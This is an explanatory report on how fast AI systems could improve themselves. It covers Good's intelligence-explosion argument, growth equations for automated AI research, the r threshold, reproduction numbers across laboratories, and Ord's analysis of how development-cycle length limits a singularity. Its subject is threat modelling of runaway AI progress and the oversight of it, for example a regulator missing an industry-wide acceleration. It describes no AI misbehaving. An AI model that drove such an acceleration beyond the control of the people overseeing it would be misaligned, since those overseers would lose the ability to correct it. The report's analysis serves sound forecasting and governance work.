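# How fast AI could improve itself, and whether controlling it requires understanding it

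## What recursive self-improvement is and what counts as fast

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which then give more help with the next ones. The term covers partial help, such as writing code for human researchers, as well as research with no people in it at all. For most of its sixty-year history the idea was pure speculation. By May 2026, however, AI systems were writing over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

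The debate is about how fast such a loop could run and whether people can control it without understanding what the systems in it can do. Much of the disagreement is about words. Two people who both expect a "fast takeoff" may expect quite different events, and someone who says recursive self-improvement has begun may mean something that was already true of computer chips decades ago.

### Good's argument

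The founding argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most authors cite as a 1965 article. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
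4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good added a proviso about control: the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it in check.

Given the definition in the first step, the second and third are hard to fault. The fourth depends on an unstated assumption. A machine that designs better than humans also has a harder task than they did, because it has to improve on its own design. The argument works only if the next improvement is no harder, relative to the new designer's ability, than the last one was relative to the previous designer's. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis and showed how it could fail. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its predecessor, the forty-ninth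 is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle but still finds the thesis plausible, because small differences in human design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing's work, for example, led to the computer, and an average person's would not have. This is evidence about what extra ability achieves on a problem of fixed difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly the problems get harder. The record from other fields is discouraging on that point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress in industries from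 agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort.

The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured, since the same argument can fail if the measure is rescaled, for example logarithmically. Chalmers therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It needs only some capacity, such as programming ability, that comes with a proportionate ability to create systems with more of that capacity. Other abilities then increase only to the extent that they correlate with that one. Introducing *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", also treats this relationship as the key issue and calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". How much new ability comes from ability put into research is an empirical question that no definition of intelligence can settle.

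### The inputs to AI progress

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model predicts text or solves tasks well. The model's quality depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and therefore also on the researchers who find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers improve the algorithms, better algorithms and more computing power produce more capable models, and those models then contribute to the research.

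They measure algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Broader estimates vary widely, as the table shows. The table's growth figures come from the same authors' survey of the evidence, except the figure for data, which comes from Chan and colleagues.

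| Input | What it does | Estimated growth | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Think of improvements and test them | Staff at leading developers: 2–3 times a year, 2023–2025 | Most coding, and a growing share of whole research tasks |
| Algorithms | Cut the computing power that a given ability requires | Efficiency: 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on method and scale | Improvements, as a product of AI research work |
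| Computing power | Trains models, runs experiments, runs the finished models | Total stock of chips: about 3.3 times a year | No chips directly; better chip designs, and revenue to buy more |
| Data | Gives models something to learn from | Internet text: too slow after 2028 to support the current pace | Practice material in mathematics and coding, where a program can check answers |

Labour is the input where AI makes the largest difference. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ. People still set research directions, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this as the bottleneck that keeps humans in the loop.

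Computing power could limit how fast AI improves itself. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If a million automated researchers had no more chips than before, they would have to wait to run their experiments. Researchers can use better software almost at once, but better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Most recent work therefore focuses on whether software improvements alone could sustain recursive self-improvement.

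### Four things under one name

Cunningham and colleagues separate four claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that there is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, as happens with nearly every technology. The second is that AI could do the research alone, making improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. This claim is about what AI is able to do, so it could be true even if companies kept their researchers because of regulation or slowness to change. The third, self-sustaining acceleration, is that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. The fourth is that growth would reach infinity in finite time, and they reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this.

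Good infers an intelligence explosion directly from the second claim. But full automation may yield only a one-time gain in speed, which diminishing returns then erode. Conversely, progress could in principle sustain its own acceleration while people still did part of the work. Whether it does depends roughly on whether a proportional gain in the technology raises the rate of further improvement by a larger proportion. The authors roughly estimate that AI has not yet crossed this threshold.

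Acceleration also doesn't have to be fast. Suppose that, with researchers and chips constant, algorithmic efficiency doubles in twelve months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This acceleration is self-sustaining, but it would take more than nine years to reach the point where efficiency doubles within a month. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first ten years, but some physical limit would end it before then.

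The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a steeper version in 1985, about processor speed. If human-level AI designs the chips it runs on, and each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' subjective time, the doublings take two years of calendar time, then one year, then six months, and so on, for a total of four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's idea, since a machine could think faster without thinking better.

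Chan and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. For practical purposes, this is a better test than whether growth becomes infinite, and a process with a ceiling can meet it. The definition doesn't specify which advances must accelerate. An AI system might become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check the result, while its wider economic usefulness grew at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues treat this narrow acceleration as a real possibility.

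### Speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on economic growth. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

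"Slow" is an odd word for this. At growth of 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years; a four-year doubling requires 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The definition is about whether the world passes through the intermediate stages or skips them. Christiano expects it to pass through them, mainly because less capable versions of a powerful AI should arrive earlier and already be useful. The blogger Raemon prefers the words "smooth" and "sharp", and argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would start contributing to AI research earlier.

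*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that economic output can also mislead about continuity. If AI accounts for one unit of a 100-unit economy and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows at 3%, total output is about 112 after one year, 205 after two and more than 1,100 after three. The first one-year doubling begins when output has risen by only about a quarter over the preceding four years. Christiano's test would therefore not count this takeoff as slow, even though AI grew smoothly throughout. A forecast is easier to check if it gives a duration in months and states separately whether a jump is expected, and in what.

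### Compilers, chips and scaffolds

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a chip can run. An optimising compiler also makes the result faster, and it can process its own source code. In the essay *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky explains that repeating this normally achieves very little, because the faster compiler still does the same job and a second pass produces the same output as the first. He also considers a compiler with a time limit, where a faster version finds more optimisations before it has to stop. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. The compiler does keep improving itself, but each point of improvement leads to only a fifth of a point more, so the total approaches 25%.

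EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, had a far more complete self-improvement loop. It used rules of thumb, including rules for changing rules, which it could also apply to themselves. It became champion of a war game without having played a human before. Then it stopped finding useful changes, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules. The share of itself that a system can rewrite is therefore a poor predictor of how much each rewrite will improve it.

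Engineers have long designed chips with software that runs on earlier chips, so chip design easily passes the feedback test. Historically, each doubling of hardware research inputs has gone with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. The loop was still not self-sustaining, because human engineers did most of the thinking and better chips did not increase the number of engineers. AI that did the design work would change this, because better chips could run more of it. Forethought puts the chance that an automated chip-technology loop would accelerate at around 65%. It would still be slower than a software loop, because training a new model takes about three months, whereas getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building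 new factories takes years.

An AI that rewrites only the program around its own model is harder to classify. That program, called a scaffold or harness, consists of the instructions, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent able to carry out tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own codebase in this way and raised its scores on two programming benchmarks in runs of about two weeks. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent can revise all of its source code while the model stays frozen. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. These systems count as self-improving only if the "self" is the whole agent, meaning model and scaffold together, because the model itself has not improved.

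Such a loop probably has a ceiling. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) reason that if quality cannot exceed 100 and an agent begins at 40, its future gains total at most 60, so they must shrink towards zero. They assume that a frozen model sets such a maximum. But they also argue that a new scaffold can enlarge the set of changes within reach. For example, an agent that writes a tool for isolating tests can then check repairs it could not check before. Progress below the ceiling might therefore come in spurts, which an inspector who looked only for retraining would miss. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it. Their arithmetic also depends on a bounded score, and a benchmark percentage has to level off by 100 even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

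A better agent is not necessarily better at improving agents, and self-improvement is recursive only if the ability to improve agents also gets better. A swap test checks this directly by giving the old and the new improver the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing the successors they produce. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems and found 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure. Only four had compared an earlier and a later version of the procedure in this way.

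## The threshold at which improvement sustains itself

AI progress sustains its own acceleration only if research ability grows faster than research difficulty. Most of the recent models of this relationship start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how researchers produce new technology.

### From human researchers to AI labour

For AI, Jones's equation is:

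dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponents λ and β describe two kinds of diminishing returns to research.

λ (lambda) is at most 1 and captures crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and spend time on coordination, so twice as many of them usually make less than twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

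β (beta) is above 0 and captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 29% with each doubling of efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

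With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. Steady growth needs a steadily growing research workforce, and Jones suggested that past technology had provided one by allowing the human population to increase. AI could do the same thing much faster. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it. So L = CA, and doubling efficiency doubles the research work that the same chips can do. Substituting CA for L gives:

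dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

A gain in efficiency now raises the growth rate by supplying more labour (through λ) and lowers it by using up ideas (through β). If the stock of chips stays constant, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1). When the two are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. When λ is smaller, efficiency keeps rising but ever more slowly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had informally described a similar threshold, where returns on reinvested thinking lead to a "fizzle" below 1, a "combustion" slightly above it and an "explosion" far above it.

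When λ exceeds β, the equation implies that A becomes infinite by a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The equation may still fit a long stretch of progress before some limit applies, much as an exponential fits the early growth of a population. The infinite result also depends on the assumption that each improvement feeds back into research instantly.

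### What r measures

Most of the literature, following a 2025 paper by Eth and Davidson, uses r for the ratio λ/β. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If the number of human researchers doubles every year, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, efficiency eventually doubles 1.2 times a year, so r is 1.2. This means r can be measured, at least in principle, from the historical growth of research effort and efficiency.

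The threshold is 1 because, once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research effort. Improvement then speeds up if doubling the effort yields more than one further doubling of efficiency, and slows down if it yields less.

In this report r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, which is 1+λ−β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. With β at 0.75, they are 0.8 and 0.85. The two numbers always fall on the same side of 1, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values aren't interchangeable. As long as λ is at most 1 and β is above 0, Ord's exponent cannot reach 2, whereas the ratio has no upper limit.

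Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat research effort as a combination of thinking and computing power for experiments, and they assign half of software progress to thinking. Only that half grows when AI labour grows, so their r is half of λ/β. Their middle values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β give an r of 1.2, whereas λ/β alone would be 2.4.

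That adjustment matters for the basic model too. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold of 1 by assuming that thinking alone drives progress. If experiments are also important and software progress doesn't make them much cheaper, the model overstates the case for acceleration. But it also understates the case by holding the stock of chips constant, when in reality it is growing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues more generally that empirical work so far has used flawed data and models, which is one reason experts disagree so much about r.

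### A worked example

Suppose that AI has just taken over all the research at a company, its chips stay constant, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4 months. In the model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table keeps λ at 0.6 and varies only β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold.

| β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
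|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 10.2 months | 67 months |

The row with r at 1.2 is on the explosive side of the threshold, but its doubling time falls by only about half over nine rounds of acceleration. The company would also find it hard to tell early on which row it was in, because after two doublings, or roughly eight months, the fastest and slowest cases are only about three weeks apart.

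The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. Davidson and Houlden's middle values also give an r of 1.2, but because λ and β are both effectively smaller, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. From the same 4-month start, ten doublings would take about 34 months. They chose 0.6 for λ without knowing of good evidence for it, so the worked example illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

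### When AI does only part of the work

All of this assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues state the threshold in a way that also covers a mixture of people and AI. They use elasticities, which are responses in percentage terms: if a 1% rise in an input raises an output by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Their basic condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds two feedback loops:

(response of new improvements to existing efficiency) + (response of new improvements to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

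The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the next ones, which in Jones's equation is 1−β. The second follows a gain around the AI loop, from better algorithms to better models and back to better algorithms. Its two responses multiply because each passes on only part, or sometimes more than all, of what it receives. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three factors:

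r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

If AI does all the research and efficiency converts directly into labour, the last two factors multiply to 1, so the requirement is the usual one that r exceed 1. Suppose instead that research still depends on people and experiments enough that a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to total research effort. If r is 1.2, the product is 0.6 and acceleration would not sustain itself. If r is 3, the product is 1.5 and acceleration could sustain itself well before AI did all the research.

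The product form also helps with the problem that intelligence has no agreed unit. AI capability appears in it both as the result of better algorithms and as the cause of more research. Changing the unit used to measure capability raises one response and lowers the other by the same factor, so the product stays the same. The result depends on how much extra research a given gain in efficiency produces.

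Other loops can add to the sum. Better AI earns revenue, and the revenue pays for more chips and data, which improve AI again. If the software loop contributed 0.6 and two loops through revenue contributed 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1, even though each loop was too weak to sustain improvement alone. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

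The responses can also change as AI improves, and a system may pass the threshold only for a while. Suppose a training method has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Halving that step repeatedly cuts the total from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. Even if progress on that step accelerates, overall efficiency can at most double until AI also learns to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are likely.

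### The reproduction number

Some of what AI contributes to research never reaches the next model. An idea may fail in testing, wait months for computing power, or turn out not to work in a larger model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes these losses in a reproduction number:

reproduction number = recursive gain × share that survives the pipeline ÷ rate at which research gets harder

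Recursive gain is how much an increase in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if there were no obstacles. The surviving share, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the fraction of this gain that remains after testing, integration, training and deployment. The rate in the denominator is how much the same increase in ability lowers research productivity by using up the easier ideas.

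In one of Burtsev's scenarios, recursive gain starts at 3, the surviving share at 0.5 and the hardening rate at 2, which gives a reproduction number of 0.75. Raising the surviving share to 0.8 would increase the reproduction number to 1.2. The company could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at testing and adopting AI's ideas, without improving the model that produces them. It could still use human reviewers, since the surviving share can be high if they work efficiently. Full autonomy doesn't guarantee a high share, because the system's results may keep failing their tests.

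Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, which makes Jones's equation a special case of Burtsev's model. The reproduction number equals λ/β, or r, if AI does all the research, all of its gains survive, and ideas get harder to find at a constant rate.

Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory 10 units ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If research is fast enough that the length of a development cycle is the main limit, the lead is multiplied by the reproduction number each cycle. At 0.8, the lead shrinks to 8 and then 6.4, because the laboratory has reached harder problems sooner and its better AI only partly makes up for that. At 1.05, the lead grows to 10.5 and then about 11, and takes about 14 cycles to double.

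Neither figure measures how fast the laboratory is progressing overall. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers, money or chips speed up the feedback and the using up of ideas equally, so the ratio between them doesn't change. A richly funded laboratory at 0.8 can easily progress faster than a small one at 1.05. In a more realistic setting, extra chips can move the threshold, for instance if they let the laboratory test ideas that would otherwise go to waste.

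Burtsev simulates different strengths of feedback. The scale of ability runs from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of the current approach. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across tasks, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more capable, is at 0.8. The reproduction numbers below follow from the paper's formulas.

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Reproduction number: start, then peak | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
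|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0, 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13, 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 0.75, 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5, 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75, 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The years themselves mean little. Burtsev set the no-feedback case to reach AGI in 2050, in line with expert surveys, and picked the feedback strengths to produce different patterns, because nobody has measured them directly. Comparing the rows is more useful. In the scenario that is weakly above the threshold, the reproduction number barely exceeds 1 and drops below it again well before AGI. Feedback is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration at any point between AGI and ASI, but that period still takes about 12 years instead of 72.

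Every scenario ends below the threshold because Burtsev assumes that research gets harder without limit as AI approaches the maximum for the current approach. A new architecture or training method could raise both that maximum and the reproduction number, so progress might accelerate in several bursts separated by slower periods. To tell whether AI is in such a burst, researchers would need to estimate, over successive development cycles, how much AI adds to research and how much harder research is becoming, because a steep benchmark curve cannot show this.

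### Several laboratories at once

Laboratories also learn from each other through papers, shared software, staff who change jobs and access to each other's models. Consider two laboratories that are each well below the threshold. An advance of 10 units at either one leads to 7 units there in the next cycle and 4 at the other. If the laboratories were isolated, the gains would shrink from 10 units to 7 and then 4.9. Because they learn from each other, their combined gains grow to 11 units in the next cycle and 12.1 in the one after.

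In the general version, a matrix lists how much each laboratory's advances contribute to further advances at every laboratory. The network's reproduction number is the factor by which advances multiply per cycle once they have spread through the network, and it equals the matrix's largest eigenvalue (its spectral radius). For the two laboratories, it is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. If they shared half as much, it would be 0.9 and the joint acceleration would disappear.

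Burtsev compares three invented networks. In the closed network, the leading laboratory is exactly at the threshold by itself and shares little. This network takes 10.4 years to reach AGI and another 6.1 to reach ASI. In the open network, every laboratory is below the threshold and total research effort is 20% lower than in the closed one, but improvements spread easily. It reaches AGI after 9.8 years and ASI only 2.8 years later. The third network consists of competing blocs, with 20% more effort than the closed one but slower exchange between blocs. It reaches AGI first, after 9.0 years, and then takes about 4.4 years to reach ASI. The parameters are again illustrative, but the mechanism implies that a regulator who examined each company separately could find all of them below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

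### Cheaper labour and more capable labour

Jones's equation counts research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Models that put AI into the equation have the same problem. Davidson and Houlden, for example, convert an increase in capability into the number of extra AI copies that would speed up progress by the same amount, a conversion they acknowledge is speculative. Ord says a model of efficiency alone describes a "labour explosion" and leaves an actual intelligence explosion still to be modelled. Ord treats such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

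Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. Efficiency is the amount of work that AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. The tasks complement each other, so a large surplus of code, say, only partly makes up for a shortage of good decisions about what to test. With the number of people and chips fixed, self-sustaining acceleration has to meet two conditions:

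Efficiency: λη > β

Capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

The symbol A now stands for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, AI work per unit of computing power rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ% (mu). The parameter σ (sigma) is between 0 and 1 and measures how far extra work on one task can compensate for less work on another. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as r > 1. The capability condition is new, and exceeding one condition cannot make up for falling short of the other.

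If AI gets cheaper to run but doesn't learn to do new tasks, research capacity can rise only to a ceiling. Suppose 10% of the tasks still require people and no task can compensate for another. Even if AI did the other 90% instantly, the company could at best move all its researchers to the remaining 10%, which they would then finish ten times as fast. Further gains in efficiency would add nothing. If tasks can partly compensate for each other, with σ at 0.5, the ceiling is a hundred times the original research capacity. In both cases, it rises only when AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks.

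How fast the human-only share has to shrink depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the accelerating case from the worked example (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5), with η = 1 and σ = 0.5, each doubling of A has to shrink the share by about 25% or more. If the share shrank by only 10% per doubling, people would gradually become the limit, and eventually each doubling would take about 1.25 times as long as the previous one, even with r at 1.2.

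Now suppose that AI gets more capable but not more efficient. A company has 100 human researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of 1,000 more. Even if AI learns every task in the laboratory, total research capacity cannot exceed that of 1,100 researchers. Automating more tasks spreads the same computing power more thinly. The AI workforce has stopped growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows just as it would with a fixed number of people.

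Tadepalli's model assumes that AI never quite reaches 100% of tasks, so the speed at which the human share shrinks matters a great deal. If AI did learn every task, human work would no longer limit improvement, and only the efficiency condition would remain. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so a shortage of chips could still limit improvement even if both conditions were met. In Tadepalli's central estimates, AI currently meets both conditions, but it only barely meets the one for efficiency.

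Researchers define the boundary between capability and efficiency differently. If a model starts writing better code at the same cost, Eth and Davidson count the change as a gain in capability. Tadepalli assumes that better work and cheaper work are interchangeable within a single task, and so counts the change as a gain in efficiency, reserving "capability" for tasks that AI could not do before. Two estimates of "capability growth" may therefore measure different things.

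Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their condition to allow for an acceleration confined to algorithms. The term represents how the effect of efficiency on broader abilities changes over time. Suppose one doubling of efficiency improves those abilities by 10%, the next by 5% and the one after by 2.5%. In the accelerating case above, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last but brings half as much improvement, so the broader abilities improve more and more slowly while the algorithms improve faster and faster.

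## How the length of each development cycle limits speed

Jones's equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. But a better training method gives AI researchers no extra ability until a developer has trained a new model with it, tested that model and put it to work. Ord, who works at Oxford University's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that generation time, much more than the size of each improvement, determines whether growth could reach infinity. Jones's equation predicts infinite growth whenever r is above 1, but that prediction fails because the equation leaves out generation time, which would also limit the speed of a real acceleration.

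### Smooth growth and growth in cycles

Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If growth is continuous, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If A instead grows in annual cycles, each of which adds A² to A, it is 2 after one year. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and after five years it is above 3.2 million. This is very fast, but A is finite at every date.

A more generous rule would not change this, because only a finite number of one-year cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if cycles shorten but never fall below some minimum length, since the loop can't get further by any date than one whose cycles were that short from the start.

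In the worked example where r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years. A minimum cycle time would prevent this by limiting how many cycles fit into that period, although the doubling time could keep shrinking. For example, if every cycle takes a year and successive cycles multiply efficiency by 2, 4 and 16, the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then 3.

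Ord therefore separates super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential, from singular growth, which reaches infinity by a finite date. The usual models merge the two. In models that raise A to a fixed power, all super-exponential growth is also singular. Some smooth equations allow super-exponential growth without a singularity, for example if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of that number. But these cases fall in a narrow range, and growth could easily leave it if researchers crowd each other or ideas get harder to find. If improvement comes in cycles with a minimum length, super-exponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case.

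A rising growth rate doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold, but it would remain finite at any finite time, however long the pattern lasted.

### How fast the cycles have to shrink

Growth to infinity becomes possible again if cycle times shrink towards zero. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into 4 years.

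Those round numbers are Ord's simplification. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses smooth equations instead. In them, the cost of computing halves every four years at first, and the halving time drops to two years once machines have doubled the size of the computer science community. The equations reach infinity in a little over four and a half years if the first year's budget buys machines equal to the whole human community, and in about 11 years with a tenth of that budget. Solomonoff thought such infinities usually mark where the equations stop being valid, and expected at least a hundredfold growth over those 11 years.

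Cycle lengths can shrink towards zero while the total time they take still grows without limit. Suppose the first cycle takes 1 year, the second 1/2 a year, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth cycles together take more than half a year, and so do the next four, the next eight, the next sixteen and every later group that doubles in size. The loop would complete more than 12,000 cycles in ten years and over 270 million in twenty, but the number completed by any given date would always be finite.

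| Cycle times in years | Total after 10 cycles | Total after 1,000 cycles | Total for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 2.9 | 7.5 | No limit |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … | Just under 4 | Almost exactly 4 | 4 |

The second and third rows correspond to a point the roboticist Hans Moravec made about Solomonoff's argument. There is no singularity if the machines' speed rises in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, but there is one if their speed rises with the square of that number.

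Ord's singularity theorem states the general rule. When improvement comes in cycles, A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The cycle times have a finite sum.
2. The gains from all the cycles add up without limit.

Ord calls the first of these conditions the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. If it fails, only finitely many cycles are complete by any date. If the second condition fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many cycles. If both hold, A passes every finite level before the total time for all the cycles has elapsed.

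Neither condition can make up for the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops, only the second of which has a singularity. In the first, cycle times shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of the cycle, and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, cycle times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but the gains are only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

The theorem classifies growth by where it would end up if nothing interfered, so it is a poor guide to which process would cause more upheaval in the first decade. Suppose both loops start with A at 1 and a first cycle of one year. The first loop completes its fourth cycle after about two years, when A has 620 digits. In the second loop, A is about 70 after fifty years, and the singularity comes after about a hundred.

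### A minimum cycle time and the phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some minimum amount of time has to pass before a loop produces an improvement, even if AI does all the work. If each trip round the loop improves AI by the same proportion, this minimum leads to four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and AI ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
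2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time stops falling. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time, suppose that each cycle brings one doubling and that no cycle can be shorter than one month. The doublings then stop speeding up after 24 cycles, which take a little over nine years. From then on, efficiency doubles every month, which is about a 4,000-fold increase each year. The minimum cycle time keeps growth finite, but by the ten-year mark the company has still completed 33 doublings, an improvement of more than eight billion times.

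The third phase depends on every cycle bringing the same proportional gain. If a growing AI workforce made each cycle's proportional gain larger than the last, growth would stay super-exponential even at the minimum cycle time. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Ord notes that the growth rate has to rise more slowly towards the end of the second phase, so a simple accelerating curve would fit only the earlier part.

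The ceiling in the fourth phase could be below the highest possible level of intelligence. The best possible neural network might be far less capable than some other kind of program using the same computing power, and the available data might contain too little about some skills for any system to learn them. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at quite different levels of capability.

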